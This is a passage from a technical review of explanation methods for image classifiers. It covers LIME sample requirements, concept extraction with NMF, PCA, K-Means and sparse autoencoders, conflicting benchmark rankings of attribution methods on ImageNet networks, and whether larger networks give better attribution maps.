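2σ / √(m − d)

where m is the number of samples and σ is the typical size of whatever the linear model fails to fit.

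Dividing the image into more features also makes each score smaller. If every feature contributes equally, each score is proportional to 1/d, so m − d must grow in proportion to d² to keep the error at the same fraction of the score. The table starts from 70 features and 500 samples and assumes that σ stays the same.

| Features | What they could be | Samples for a unique fit | Samples for the same relative error |
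|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | superpixels | 71 | 500 |
| 784 | pixels of an MNIST digit | 785 | 55,000 |
| 12,544 | 2 × 2 blocks of a photograph | 12,545 | 14 million |
| 50,176 | pixels of a photograph | 50,177 | 220 million |

The evidence in a real photograph is more concentrated than this, and LIME's penalty on non-zero scores exploits that, so fewer samples may be enough. Still, the third row shows roughly how large a problem Yeh and colleagues faced with 2 × 2 blocks.

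Superpixels keep the number of features d small, but the pixels have to be grouped before anyone knows what the network uses. If one pixel raises the output by 3 and another in the same superpixel lowers it by 3, the superpixel scores 0 and the explanation shows neither effect.

The starting point of 70 features and 500 samples comes from He and colleagues, who varied both settings for LIME on a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10. In their trend tests, faithfulness rose with the number of segments and samples, but very little beyond 70 segments or 500 samples. They recommend these values as a balance between computation and faithfulness.

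The figure of 70 segments may not carry over to larger images. Each segment of a CIFAR-10 image cut into 70 has about 15 pixels, close to the 16 in the white square that two of the three trend tests use. The gains may have levelled off because the segments had shrunk to the size of that square. In a 224 × 224 photograph, 70 segments have about 717 pixels each. Keeping them at about 15 pixels would take about 3,400 segments and, by the formula above, about a million samples.

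The number of features an explanation needs depends on the content of the images as well as their size. Parekh and colleagues ran LIME with 40 chunks of 2 × 2 pixels on several datasets. Its fidelity to the network was 95.6% on MNIST, 67.3% on FashionMNIST and 31.5% on CIFAR-10. MNIST and FashionMNIST have the same image size, number of classes and type of network, so none of these can explain the drop between them. Clothes fill more of the picture than pen strokes do, which may be why the same 40 chunks miss more of the evidence.

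### From activations to extracted features

LeNet-5, a classic network for recognizing handwritten digits, has 16 feature maps in its second convolutional layer. ResNet-50 has 2,048 in its last convolutional layer. This number is a design choice and stays the same whether the network sorts photographs into ten classes or a thousand.

Nobody can read 2,048 heatmaps for one photograph, and a single channel may respond to several unrelated patterns. Researchers therefore look for a more readable set of features, usually in four steps:

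1. Run many images through the network and store the chosen layer's activations in a matrix A, with one row per image.
2. Approximate A by a product UVᵀ. Each column of V is an extracted feature, and each row of U gives the amount of every feature in one image.
3. Change the amounts in U, pass UVᵀ through the remaining layers and record how the class score responds.
4. Compare UVᵀ with A to measure what the approximation lost.

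*A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) shows that the common methods differ mainly in the restrictions they place on step 2. K-Means clustering allows one feature per image. Principal component analysis (PCA) requires the features to be at right angles to each other. Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) forbids negative numbers in U and V. A sparse autoencoder computes U with a small network and limits how many amounts can be non-zero.

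Suppose a layer has three channels, and its activations are (2, 2, 0) for a picture of fur, (0, 0, 3) for grass and (2, 2, 3) for a dog on grass. With two features, NMF can use (1, 1, 0) for fur and (0, 0, 1) for grass. The third picture is then 2 × fur + 3 × grass, and the reconstruction is exact. K-Means with two clusters has to represent two of the pictures by their average. The error is smallest when it groups the dog on grass with the grass, which gives an average of (1, 1, 3) and a relative error of 0.34.

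If the score for "dog" is h₁ + h₂ − h₃, the dog on grass scores 1. Fur contributes 4 and grass contributes −3.

Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, use NMF on one ImageNet class at a time. They take random crops of the images that the network assigned to the class, average each feature map over its positions and factorise the result. For "chain saw", the features seemed to show the engine, the blade, a human head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk. To find out which of these matter, they multiply the amount of each feature by a random number Mᵢ between 0 and 1 and watch the output Y. The importance of feature i is its total Sobol index:

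Sᵢ = E[ Var(Y when only Mᵢ varies) ] / Var(Y)

In their deletion and insertion tests, which removed or added whole features, this ranking did better than one based on gradients. But the index has no sign, so in the dog example, where the index is 16/25 = 0.64 for fur and 9/25 = 0.36 for grass, grass looks like a moderately important feature of "dog" when it is evidence against that class.

### What the reconstruction leaves out

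In 2023, Fel and colleagues compared the methods on ten ImageNet classes, applying each one to the layer just before the output. The results here are for ResNet50. To measure instability, they extracted features from different subsets of the images, paired the most similar features and compared their directions.

| Method | Relative reconstruction error (lower is better) | Share of amounts equal to zero | Instability (lower is better) |
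|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| NMF | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.14 |
| K-Means | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.08 |

K-Means uses one feature per image, so an unused share of 0.95 implies about 20 features per class. With 20 features, PCA would use all of them for each image and NMF about 11. PCA reconstructs activations best but is the least stable. Its reconstructions can also contain negative activations, which a ReLU never outputs, so the remaining layers may receive inputs unlike those from any real image. Fel and colleagues prefer NMF as a compromise.

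An error of 0.57 is large. Squared, it means that the NMF features miss about a third of the activations' squared size. Let r be the missing part of one image's activations, and let w be the weights of the final linear layer. The class score is then

f = Σᵢ uᵢ(vᵢ · w) + r · w + b

The features account for the sum but not for r · w. Fel and colleagues prove that gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and occlusion rank features optimally at this layer for deletion and insertion. The proof assumes the reconstruction is exact, so it doesn't cover r · w.

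The missing term can be important even when the reconstruction error is small. For example, if the activations are (10, 1) and the weights are (0, 5), dropping the second channel removes only about 1% of the activations' squared size but the entire class score of 5. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) similarly notes that squared error in sparse autoencoders measures distance in activation space, not whether a given target can still be predicted from the reconstruction.

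### Does the number of classes set the number of features?

FLINT, the interpreter from Parekh and colleagues, offers the best comparison across datasets, because the method stays nearly the same throughout.

| Dataset | Network | Classes | Features | Features per class | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | LeNet type | 10 | 25 | 2.5 | 98.7% |
| FashionMNIST | LeNet type | 10 | 25 | 2.5 | 91.5% |
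| QuickDraw | ResNet18 type | 10 | 24 | 2.4 | 90.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet18 type | 10 | 36 | 3.6 | 93.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet18 type | 100 | 72 | 0.7 | 85.2% |
| CUB-200 | ResNet18 | 200 | 180 | 0.9 | 80.0% |

From CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100, the number of classes rises tenfold while the number of features only doubles, and fidelity falls by eight points. In many of the remaining disagreements, the interpreter still ranks the network's class highly. The network's class is among the interpreter's top five for 97.3% of CIFAR-100 images and 96.7% of the bird photographs.

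Network depth doesn't predict the number of features either. Explanations for the LeNet on FashionMNIST and the much deeper ResNet18 on QuickDraw have almost the same number of features and almost the same fidelity.

These numbers are the researchers' choices, though, and some are higher than necessary. Parekh and colleagues also varied the number of features on two of the datasets:

| Features | MNIST: fidelity | MNIST: reconstruction error | QuickDraw: fidelity | QuickDraw: reconstruction error |
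|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 87.4% | 0.058 | 19.5% | 0.094 |
| 8 | 97.5% | 0.053 | 57.6% | 0.079 |
| 25 (MNIST) or 24 (QuickDraw) | 98.8% | 0.029 | 90.8% | 0.069 |

Eight features are nearly enough for digits but far too few for sketches, even though both datasets have ten classes. The sketch network was also deeper, so the comparison can't show whether the images or the network caused the difference.

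In principle, two features are enough for any number of classes. For example, the weights of ten classes could be ten arrows of equal length, fanned out from the origin between the horizontal and the vertical. An image whose two features point along the seventh arrow then gets its highest score for class seven. Such an interpreter could have perfect fidelity, but nearly every class would use both features, and neither feature would mean anything to a reader. Parekh and colleagues saw a milder version of this with four features on MNIST, where single features stood for too many classes and their visualisations became muddled.

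The number of features an explanation needs depends more on whether classes share features than on how many classes there are. FLINT shares features across classes, and on the larger datasets it has fewer features than classes. Fel and colleagues extract features for each class separately. At 20 per class, all of ImageNet would need 20,000 features, about ten times the number of channels in the layer. Many of these would probably be near-duplicates, since grass, for example, appears behind many animals.

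The number of features in the dictionary also differs from the number a reader sees for one image. On CIFAR-10, FLINT has 36 features, but in one run images had on average only 2.6 features whose contribution was more than a fifth of the largest.

### Counting paths instead of features

Kroeger and Bindschaedler (2025), in *Cluster Paths*, use features from several layers. They cluster the activations of each chosen layer with K-Means and describe an image by its path through the clusters, such as 2 → 5 → 1. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, tries to predict the network's output from this path alone. Kroeger and Bindschaedler call the rate at which the forest and the network agree "faithfulness", but it measures fidelity.

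They tested this on a small convolutional network that sorts celebrity portraits into five hair types.

| Clusters the random forest sees | Agreement with the network |
|---|---|
| Final layer only, 5 clusters | 71% |
| Intermediate layers only | 78% |
| All layers, 5 clusters in the final one | 81% |
| All layers, 10 clusters in the final one | 88% |
| All layers, 15 clusters in the final one | about 90% |

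Using more than 15 clusters brought little further gain. Kroeger and Bindschaedler conclude that the intermediate layers provide a lot of context about the decision, which is true of the clusters. But the exact activations of the final layer already determine the predicted class. Rounding them to one of five clusters loses information, and the intermediate clusters restore some of it. The rise from 71% to 81% therefore reflects the coarse clustering more than where the network makes its decision.

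The number of possible paths is the product of the cluster counts in all the layers, so doubling the clusters in one layer doubles the number of paths. The analysis of a vision transformer trained on ImageNet used only four layers, with 20, 20, 20 and 100 clusters, which allows 800,000 paths. Only 28,712 of them occurred, but that is still a lot to read. The 1,000 most common paths covered 47% of the images, while 40 paths had covered 93% of the predictions on the portraits.

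The portraits had one to three final-layer clusters per class, but the ImageNet network had one for every ten classes. Predictions based only on these 100 clusters can cover at most 100 of the 1,000 classes. If the network's answers are spread evenly over the classes, those predictions can match at most 10% of the answers. The rest would have to come from the intermediate layers, so we can't use the 90% from the portraits to estimate the figure for ImageNet.

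### Dictionaries with thousands of features

Sparse autoencoders, by contrast, extract more features than the layer has dimensions but allow only a few to be active at a time. The TopK variant, for example, keeps the k strongest and sets the others to zero. Most recent work on images uses large vision transformers such as DINOv2, which learns from unlabelled photographs, and CLIP, which learns from photographs with captions. Neither has class scores of its own, so these studies provide more evidence about reconstruction than about what drives a classification.

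*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) trained autoencoders with 8,192 features on COCO, a dataset of photographs of everyday scenes. The table shows the residual, the part of the activations that the autoencoder did not reconstruct.

| Network | 32 active features | 64 active | 128 active |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 base | 0.392 | 0.348 | 0.301 |
| DINOv2 large | 0.395 | 0.360 | 0.322 |
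| ViT-MAE large | 0.339 | 0.278 | 0.233 |
| ViT-MAE huge | 0.318 | 0.272 | 0.233 |

Quadrupling the number of active features cut the residual by a fifth to a third. Network size had much less effect, and in no consistent direction. DINOv2 large, which has twice as many layers as the base version, was slightly harder to reconstruct, but the larger ViT-MAE was slightly easier or about the same. These results, like FLINT's, don't support a rule that deeper networks need more features.

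The data seem to matter more. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026), larger dictionaries steadily reduced the reconstruction error on new COCO images for both CLIP and DINOv2. On the CUB bird photographs, the error rose with dictionary size for two of the three types of autoencoder. The paper suggests that the larger dictionaries overfit because the bird dataset is too simple for so many features. The useful number of features may therefore depend on how varied the images are. The number of classes is a poor measure of that variety, since all 200 classes in CUB are birds.

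### Why more isn't always better

On the images used for the extraction, the best large dictionary can't do worse than the best small one, because it could simply leave the extra features unused. For PCA, the error with k features is exactly

√( Σ_{i>k} λᵢ / Σᵢ λᵢ )

where λᵢ is the squared size of the activations along the i-th feature, in descending order. Each new feature removes one term from the upper sum, and the largest go first, so the gains shrink. FLINT on MNIST and the portraits in Cluster Paths both show this flattening.

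The explanation also gets longer. Parekh and colleagues tried to keep it short by penalising active features. On QuickDraw, raising the penalty strength from 1 to 3 left fidelity at about 91%, but raising it to 5 reduced fidelity to 82.9%.

Extra features can also make the result depend on chance. Suppose the activations form two tight, equally sized clumps. K-Means finds both every time when it uses two clusters, but with three it has to split one of them. Splitting either clump reduces the error equally, so which one it splits depends on the random start. Running the extraction twice could therefore give different features from the same network.

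Reconstruction error doesn't show whether retraining would produce the same features. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) trained several types of sparse autoencoder on DINOv2 with different random seeds and measured how well the features from different runs matched. With about 32 active features, every type explained 93 to 96% of the variance, but the match ranged from 0.67 for Matryoshka autoencoders to 0.88 for TopK autoencoders. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that no method based on reconstruction alone can reliably separate features that always occur together. If every goldfish in the dataset is in a bowl, the autoencoder may learn "goldfish" and "bowl" as one feature or as two arbitrary mixtures, however large the dictionary is.

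CRAFT adds features only where a reader needs them. If a feature is hard to understand, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops in which it is strongest and factorises their activations again at an earlier layer. Fel and colleagues showed people a crop and asked whether it fitted better with the original group or the smaller one. About 75% of both machine learning experts and laypeople chose the smaller group. This is evidence that people find the finer features more coherent, which makes them more plausible, but it doesn't show that the network uses "fluffy ears" and "nose" separately.

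There is no formula for the number of features, so Parekh and colleagues suggest using the smallest number beyond which fidelity hardly improves. Kroeger and Bindschaedler choose their cluster counts in much the same way. The search has to be repeated for each network and dataset, and it doesn't account for stability. Running the extraction with two or three random seeds at each candidate number, and keeping only the features that recur across seeds, would help with stability. This would take only modest extra computation, since the classifier doesn't need retraining.

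## Which methods do best on ImageNet networks?

No attribution method is consistently best on ImageNet networks. Among the established methods, Expected Gradients has the best record, and averaging over several baselines usually helps. But two benchmarks that share 14 methods rank them in unrelated orders, and much of the difference seems to come from how the researchers measured faithfulness and masked the images.

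### Seventeen methods, twenty metrics

Klein, Lüth and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, a benchmark called LATEC, in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024). It has 11 metrics for faithfulness, six for robustness and three for complexity (how concise a map is). The image part covers ImageNet, retina scans and aerial photographs, with three networks: ResNet50, the smaller convolutional network EfficientNet-b0, and DeiT, a vision transformer. Three of the 17 methods use attention weights, so they ran only on DeiT. The published ranks combine results from all three datasets and all three networks.

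DeepSHAP had the best average rank for faithfulness (4.8 out of 17), followed by Expected Gradients (5.9). Both average over many baselines and ranked higher than their single-baseline counterparts, DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients (7.5 each). Klein and colleagues recommend Expected Gradients as a first choice because it also ranked best for robustness.

Most of the other differences are small. If a metric ranked 17 methods at random, the ranks would have a standard deviation of 4.9, and the average of 11 unrelated rankings would vary around 9 by about

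4.9 / √11 ≈ 1.5

Eleven of the 17 methods have averages between 7.1 and 9.5, which is no more spread than chance would produce.

Klein and colleagues also tested whether the faithfulness metrics agreed on each method more than random rankings would. On average, they did in only 44% of cases. They agreed on Expected Gradients in all nine combinations of dataset and network, and on occlusion in none. They also agreed on KernelSHAP in seven of the nine, but its average rank was poor, at 14.3.

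Some of the disagreement between the metrics is related to the shape of the mask. Grad-CAM ranked third on IROF, which removes whole segments, but twelfth on deletion. Two closely related methods took the top two places on IROF but ranked 13th and 14th on deletion. Integrated Gradients ranked first on deletion and sixth on IROF.

LATEC also offers some evidence on scale. LIME had the worst faithfulness rank on images (14.7 out of 17) but the best on point clouds (5.2 out of 14), which have far fewer inputs. The complexity metrics may also scale poorly. Their inventors presented them on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The metrics treat every pixel separately, so they rate a compact Grad-CAM blob as more complex than scattered single pixels.

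The benchmark has no random baseline, so it can't show whether even the top method is a good guide to the network.

### Making missing patches familiar

Most of LATEC's faithfulness metrics test the network on images unlike its training data. *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2024) addresses this by fine-tuning the network on ImageNet for 30 epochs with one random patch blanked out in half of the training images, so that a missing patch is no longer unusual. Unlike ROAR, this approach uses one network for all attribution methods, and the position of the blank patch carries no information about the class.

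The test then removes each patch in turn and compares the fall in the logit with the sum of the scores in that patch:

IDSDS = average over images of ρ( Σφᵢ over i in patch m, f(x) − f(x without patch m) )

Here ρ is the rank correlation across the patches of one image. Using 64 patches instead of 16 gave similar rankings.

Fine-tuning barely changed ResNet-50's accuracy on whole images (76.1% before, 76.9% after), but it raised accuracy from 41.9% to 54.0% on images missing the patch whose removal did the most damage. Removing that patch lowered accuracy by 34 points before fine-tuning and 23 points after, so perhaps a third of the original drop occurred because the altered images were unfamiliar to the network. The true share could be smaller, because the network may also have learned to rely on other parts of the image.

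Across 23 attribution methods, signed scores often did better than their absolute values, which contradicts earlier work. The earlier example, 3a + 2b − d, shows one reason. Dropping the signs ranks d above c, which would lower the correlation on this test from 1 to 0.8.

Noise is probably another reason. With 16 patches, each patch has 3,136 pixels. If the noise in the pixels' scores is independent, summing them multiplies the noise by √3,136 = 56 and any signal they all share by 3,136, so the sum has 56 times the signal-to-noise ratio of a single pixel. Taking absolute values before summing prevents the noise from cancelling.

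Occlusion with the same patches would score a perfect 1, because the test uses the effect of removing one patch as the true measure of that patch's importance. The test therefore misses redundant evidence, just as occlusion does. Hesse and colleagues accept this limitation on the grounds that any explanation simpler than the network has to approximate it.

Networks designed to be explained, such as BagNet-33, also got more faithful maps than standard ones in this test. BagNet-33 classifies a photograph from small patches. The test can compare networks because it uses a rank correlation, which doesn't depend on the size of the logits.

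### Does the path need a generative model?

Integrated Gradients with a black baseline follows a straight path through dimmed versions of the photograph and gives dark pixels no credit. Several recent methods instead follow a curved path through images from a generative model. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (Kavak and Wachinger, 2026) tests what the generator contributes. It compares 15 methods on nine metrics, using photographs from ImageNet and from collections of pets and flowers. The networks are ResNet-50 and PVT-v2-B2, a vision transformer whose feature grid shrinks in stages.

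A generative path changes both the starting image and the route. If the endpoints are fixed, the route affects only how credit is divided among features, because the attributions always sum to f(x) − f(x′). For example, if f(x) = x₁x₂ and the path runs from (0, 0) to (1, 1), a straight line gives each input ½, while raising x₁ first and then x₂ gives all the credit to x₂.

The researchers removed the parts of the method one at a time, counting significant differences for each metric, dataset and network:

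- **Straightening the path.** With a diffusion model, the straight path did better in 33 of 48 comparisons and worse in three. With PixelDiT, a generator with straighter paths to begin with, it did better in 10 and worse in 13.
- **Swapping the starting images between photographs.** This helped in 33 of 96 comparisons and hurt in seven.
- **Starting from random noise, with no generator.** One noise image beat the diffusion paths in 40 of 48 comparisons and never lost. Against PixelDiT it won 23 and lost five.

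The generator therefore adds little, although the evidence against curved paths is weaker for PixelDiT. The table shows results on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. "Correlation" takes random sets of 5% of the input values and compares each set's summed scores with the change in output.

| Method | ResNet-50: deletion (lower is better) | Insertion | Correlation | PVT-v2-B2: deletion (lower is better) | Insertion | Correlation |
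|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.086 | 0.105 | 0.055 | 0.269 | 0.395 | 0.055 |
| Integrated Gradients, black baseline | 0.123 | 0.126 | 0.031 | 0.344 | 0.368 | 0.001 |
| Expected Gradients | 0.064 | 0.174 | 0.060 | 0.235 | 0.513 | 0.026 |
| PixelDiT path | 0.067 | 0.149 | 0.050 | 0.186 | 0.447 | 0.053 |
| Integrated Gradients, one noise baseline | 0.064 | 0.163 | 0.049 | 0.167 | 0.463 | 0.063 |
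| Integrated Gradients, 16 noise baselines | 0.040 | 0.271 | 0.151 | 0.116 | 0.598 | 0.176 |

Replacing the black baseline with noise roughly halved the deletion score on both networks. Averaging over 16 noise images, Kavak and Wachinger's own proposed method, ranked first on seven of the nine metrics over all datasets. That ranking excludes the methods they ran only on ResNet-50.

The winning method also used 1,600 gradient steps instead of the standard 100. With one noise image, it wasn't clearly better than Expected Gradients, which had better insertion scores on both networks. Kavak and Wachinger didn't test Expected Gradients with 1,600 steps, so they haven't shown that noise makes a better baseline than real photographs.

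Extra computation alone wasn't enough. Sixteen different routes from one noise image, also with 1,600 steps, left the ResNet-50 correlation at 0.046. Averaging 16 maps with independent noise can raise a small correlation up to fourfold (√16). Using 16 baselines raised the correlation about threefold on both networks, so noise reduction could explain the whole gain.

The highest correlation on ResNet-50 is only 0.151, so the scores account for about 2% (0.151 squared) of the variation in the output when scattered pixels are removed. The comparison also leaves out DeepSHAP, KernelSHAP, LIME and plain Grad-CAM.

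The choice of metrics mattered a great deal. In the pointing game on ResNet-50, Guided Backpropagation hit the object in 89.4% of the photographs, close to the best method's 90.3%. But its maps for different classes were nearly the same (a similarity of 0.955), and its correlation was −0.001.

### Training a method on its own test

Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *DeepFaith*, train a transformer to produce maps that score well on ten faithfulness metrics. The transformer takes a photograph in 196 patches and returns a score for each. To train it, the researchers first run 14 existing methods on the training photographs and grade the resulting maps on the ten metrics. For ImageNet, they discard any map in roughly the worst 13% on any metric, and the transformer learns to imitate the rest. Training then shifts towards an objective based on the correlation between summed scores and output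 changes, much like Sensitivity-n. They evaluate the finished explainer on the same ten metrics they used to filter its training maps.

On ImageNet with ResNet50, DeepFaith had the best average rank across ten metrics, 3.3 out of 15, ahead of LRP at 4.5. It came first on only two of the metrics. On deletion it came sixth, scoring 0.106 against 0.078 for Integrated Gradients (lower is better). Its average was the best because it rarely ranked low on any metric, which is what the filter selects for.

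Guo and colleagues also prove that one map can be optimal on all ten metrics. The proof assumes that some map gives the best possible correlation for every choice of patches to remove, but the function max(a, b) has no such map. At a = b = 1, the output drops by 0 when nothing is removed, by 0 when only a is removed, and by 1 when both are removed. A map's scores match these drops perfectly only if a's score is zero. If b is removed alone instead of a, then b's score must be zero. A map that gives both a score of zero matches neither set of drops.

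Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026), in *Learn to Rank*, train an explainer called AHA directly on deletion and insertion. Both metrics depend on a ranking, which changes in jumps and so provides no useful gradient. AHA therefore learns from a soft ranking. It compares the score aᵢ of each image region with evenly spaced target values pⱼ:

Lᵢⱼ = −(aᵢ − pⱼ)²

After adding some noise, the algorithm turns these numbers into weights and rescales the rows and columns until each sums to 1. A region can then be 70% in first place and 30% in second, and the training procedure fades it out accordingly. Training minimizes the explainer's deletion score minus its insertion score.

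The table compares AHA with two other methods, TIS and MDA, on 5,000 ImageNet photographs and ViT-B/16, a standard vision transformer. TIS removes subsets of patches and measures how the output changes. MDA searches for the best order and size of the attribution scores separately for each photograph. The MAS metric is a version of deletion and insertion that also depends on the size of the attribution scores, and the ROAD metric fills removed regions using their surroundings. Higher values in the table are better.

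| Method | Insertion minus deletion | MAS | ROAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIS | 0.565 | 0.230 | 0.543 |
| MDA | 0.624 | 0.497 | 0.498 |
| AHA | 0.716 | 0.471 | 0.555 |

AHA leads clearly on the measure it was trained for but does slightly worse than MDA on MAS, which is closer to MDA's objective. AHA also leads on ROAD, which suggests that it does more than exploit one kind of mask, although ROAD is still closely related to deletion.

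A transfer experiment gives some reason to doubt that high scores show faithfulness. Schinagl and colleagues explained ViT-B/16 with maps from an AHA explainer trained for ViT-B/32, a network with larger patches. The explainer scored 0.650 on insertion minus deletion, higher than MDA run on ViT-B/16 itself. They suggest that networks that classify correctly tend to rely on similar evidence. A map may also do very well on these metrics by highlighting the object, regardless of how a particular network uses it.

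Once trained, DeepFaith and the basic version of AHA don't use the network to produce their maps. Replacing the network's weights with random numbers would leave the maps unchanged, so both methods would fail the parameter randomisation test. Schinagl and colleagues ran a milder version of this experiment. They fine-tuned ViT-B/16 with a white circle in every training picture of sunglasses, and it learned to use the circle. The existing explainer kept highlighting the usual features of sunglasses. Its maps moved to the circle only after a few extra training steps on each picture with the fine-tuned network.

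### How much do a method's settings matter?

*SAM* (Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen, 2020) studied seven methods on 1,735 ImageNet photographs, using GoogLeNet, ResNet-50 and versions of both trained to resist adversarial changes. Running LIME again with another random seed often changed its map. Occlusion's maps depended on patch size. For a tennis ball 84 pixels wide on a black background, patches of up to 29 pixels produced a blank map, because covering part of the ball hardly affected the output. For a ball 19 pixels wide, large patches highlighted an area bigger than the ball.

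Small differences between maps could also affect localisation error. Changing the size of a 53-pixel patch by one pixel left the maps almost identical, but the error for a typical photograph varied by about 10% of its average.

Benchmarks can hide this variation. When Bansal and colleagues averaged LIME's insertion scores over all 1,735 photographs, changing the number of superpixels moved the average 130 times as much as changing the seed. A new seed presumably helps on some photographs and hurts on others, and averaging that many independent effects shrinks them by a factor of about 42. Changing the number of superpixels can shift all the scores in the same direction. Someone choosing a method can therefore mostly ignore the seed, but it still matters when a doctor relies on the explanation of a single scan.

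Later results fit this account. For some methods, benchmark rankings depend as much on the settings as on the method. When Klein and colleagues varied the settings of their top five methods within reasonable limits, the ranking remained stable, but LIME and KernelSHAP depended strongly on how the researchers divided the image. In Kavak and Wachinger's results on ResNet-50, Integrated Gradients had a worse deletion score than gradient times input with a black baseline, but a better score with a noise baseline.

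### Two rankings of the same methods

Guo and colleagues used the same 14 attribution methods as LATEC, so their results can be compared directly. The table gives the average faithfulness ranks of 12 of these methods; lower numbers are better.

| Method | Klein and colleagues, all image datasets (of 17) | Guo and colleagues, ImageNet with ResNet50 (of 15) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSHAP | 4.8 | 9.3 |
| Expected Gradients | 5.9 | 6.4 |
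| Gradient times input | 7.1 | 10.7 |
| Integrated Gradients | 7.5 | 5.4 |
| DeepLIFT | 7.5 | 8.4 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 7.6 | 10.4 |
| Grad-CAM | 8.0 | 7.0 |
| Occlusion | 9.3 | 10.9 |
| Gradient | 10.7 | 10.6 |
| LRP | 12.5 | 4.5 |
| KernelSHAP | 14.3 | 8.9 |
| LIME | 14.7 | 8.5 |

The rank correlation between the two lists is zero across all 14 methods. Only Expected Gradients is near the top of both, and its rank depends on the network. In Guo and colleagues' results, it ranked tenth of the 14 with EfficientNet on ImageNet.

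The studies disagree most about LRP, possibly because they score the maps at different resolutions. Klein and colleagues attribute LRP's low rank to maps that concentrate on very few pixels and miss other important ones. Guo and colleagues scored patches, which spreads each pixel's attribution over its neighbourhood. Scoring patches may also explain why averaging over baselines helped in LATEC but not in Guo and colleagues' study, where Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT ranked above Expected Gradients and DeepSHAP. If averaging mainly removes pixel noise, it would help less when each score covers a whole patch.

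The results for LIME and KernelSHAP probably reflect the settings more than the methods. Guo and colleagues gave each method only ten samples per image, enough to determine the scores of at most nine features. LIME still came second on insertion, which casts doubt on insertion as a measure of faithfulness unless the images were divided into very few segments.

Other disagreements come from the choice of metric. Squared gradients did better in ROAR, while Hesse and colleagues found that keeping the sign helps. Using the same ResNet-50 on ImageNet, Kavak and Wachinger found that the signed gradient did better on deletion (0.107 against 0.124, where lower is better), but the absolute gradient did better on insertion (0.162 against 0.106, where higher is better).

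The choice of masking can also reverse a ranking. Schinagl and colleagues averaged results over black, grey and blurred replacements on the full ImageNet validation set, and TIS beat MDA on insertion minus deletion by 0.496 to 0.456. MDA won by 0.624 to 0.565 in the table above, which follows MDA's own procedure. That procedure uses black for deletion and an adjusted blur for insertion. It also keeps only photographs that the network classifies with high confidence, so the choice of images may have contributed to the reversal.

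The explanation based on resolution would be easy to test because Klein and colleagues published all 326,790 of their maps. Anyone could average the image maps over patches, rerun the metrics and check whether LRP ranks higher.

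## Do larger networks, or networks of another design, give better attributions?

Making a network larger doesn't reliably improve its attribution maps, but changing its design can make them much better or much worse. Most of the evidence comes from localisation tests, so a low score can mean that the map is wrong or that the network relied on something outside the marked area.

### From ResNet-18 to ViT-L/16

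Cedro and Chlebus (*Beyond the Black Box*, 2024) trained four ResNets, 18 to 101 layers deep, to tell lung X-rays of COVID-19 patients from those of healthy people. They compared the attribution maps with areas that radiologists had marked. The networks didn't differ significantly in 11 of 12 statistical tests, though they trained each network only once.

Their follow-up, *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, covers 11 networks and three datasets: the same X-rays, photographs of pets, and chest X-rays with and without pneumothorax (a collapsed lung). They trained four ResNets and three DenseNets from scratch and fine-tuned four pretrained networks, including the vision transformers ViT-B/16, with 86 million parameters, and ViT-L/16, with 303 million. They trained each network three times and used 200 test images per run.

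One of their two metrics, Relevance Rank Accuracy, is the fraction of the K highest-scored pixels that fall inside the marked region, where K is the number of pixels in that region. A random map should therefore score about the fraction of the image that the region covers.

| Dataset (random map) | Method | ResNet-18 | ResNet-101 | DenseNet-121 | DenseNet-201 | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
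| COVID-19 (0.18) | Integrated Gradients | 0.228 | 0.226 | 0.211 | 0.210 | 0.211 | 0.214 |
| | Grad-CAM | 0.258 | 0.253 | 0.221 | 0.323 | 0.195 | 0.203 |
| Pets (0.30) | Integrated Gradients | 0.347 | 0.348 | 0.357 | 0.356 | 0.350 | 0.328 |
| | Grad-CAM | 0.368 | 0.411 | 0.383 | 0.368 | 0.313 | 0.315 |
| Pneumothorax (0.014) | Integrated Gradients | 0.029 | 0.023 | 0.032 | 0.030 | 0.026 | 0.023 |
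| | Grad-CAM | 0.014 | 0.013 | 0.024 | 0.017 | 0.009 | 0.016 |

Grad-CAM improved with network size in a few cases, such as the DenseNets on COVID-19, but there is no general trend. Most scores are also not far above those of a random map.

The researchers ran 90 tests for differences within a family of networks, one for each combination of five methods, two metrics, three datasets and three families. After correction for multiple testing, 42 were significant, and the largest network came first in 11 of these. Chance alone would put it first in about 14, since it would lead a quarter of the time among the four ResNets, a third among the three DenseNets and half between the two transformers. The result is therefore weak evidence that size does harm and no evidence that it helps. The differences were mostly negligible to small. The tests also treat the 600 images per network as independent,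 although only three trained copies of each network processed them, so some significant results may reflect chance differences between training runs.

The other metric, Dual-Polarity Precision, averages the share of positive attribution inside the marked region and the share of negative attribution outside it. It has a blind spot. If a share q of the positive attribution and the same share q of the negative attribution fall inside, the result is

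(q + (1 − q)) / 2 = 0.5

for any q. A map with all its scores on the diseased tissue but with random signs does no better than one that scatters them over the whole image. The plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and GradientSHAP (a close relative of Expected Gradients) all scored between 0.495 and 0.504 on every network and dataset. The 27 tests that combine this metric with these three methods therefore say very little about where the attribution fell.

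Larger networks also had little room to improve accuracy on two of the datasets, because ResNet-18 already classified the COVID-19 X-rays and the pets almost perfectly. We therefore can't learn from these tasks what happens when a larger network learns something that a smaller one can't. The results still fit He and colleagues' conclusion that data complexity matters more than network complexity. Woerl and colleagues found that depth and width have opposite effects on retraining noise, so parameter count is a crude measure anyway.

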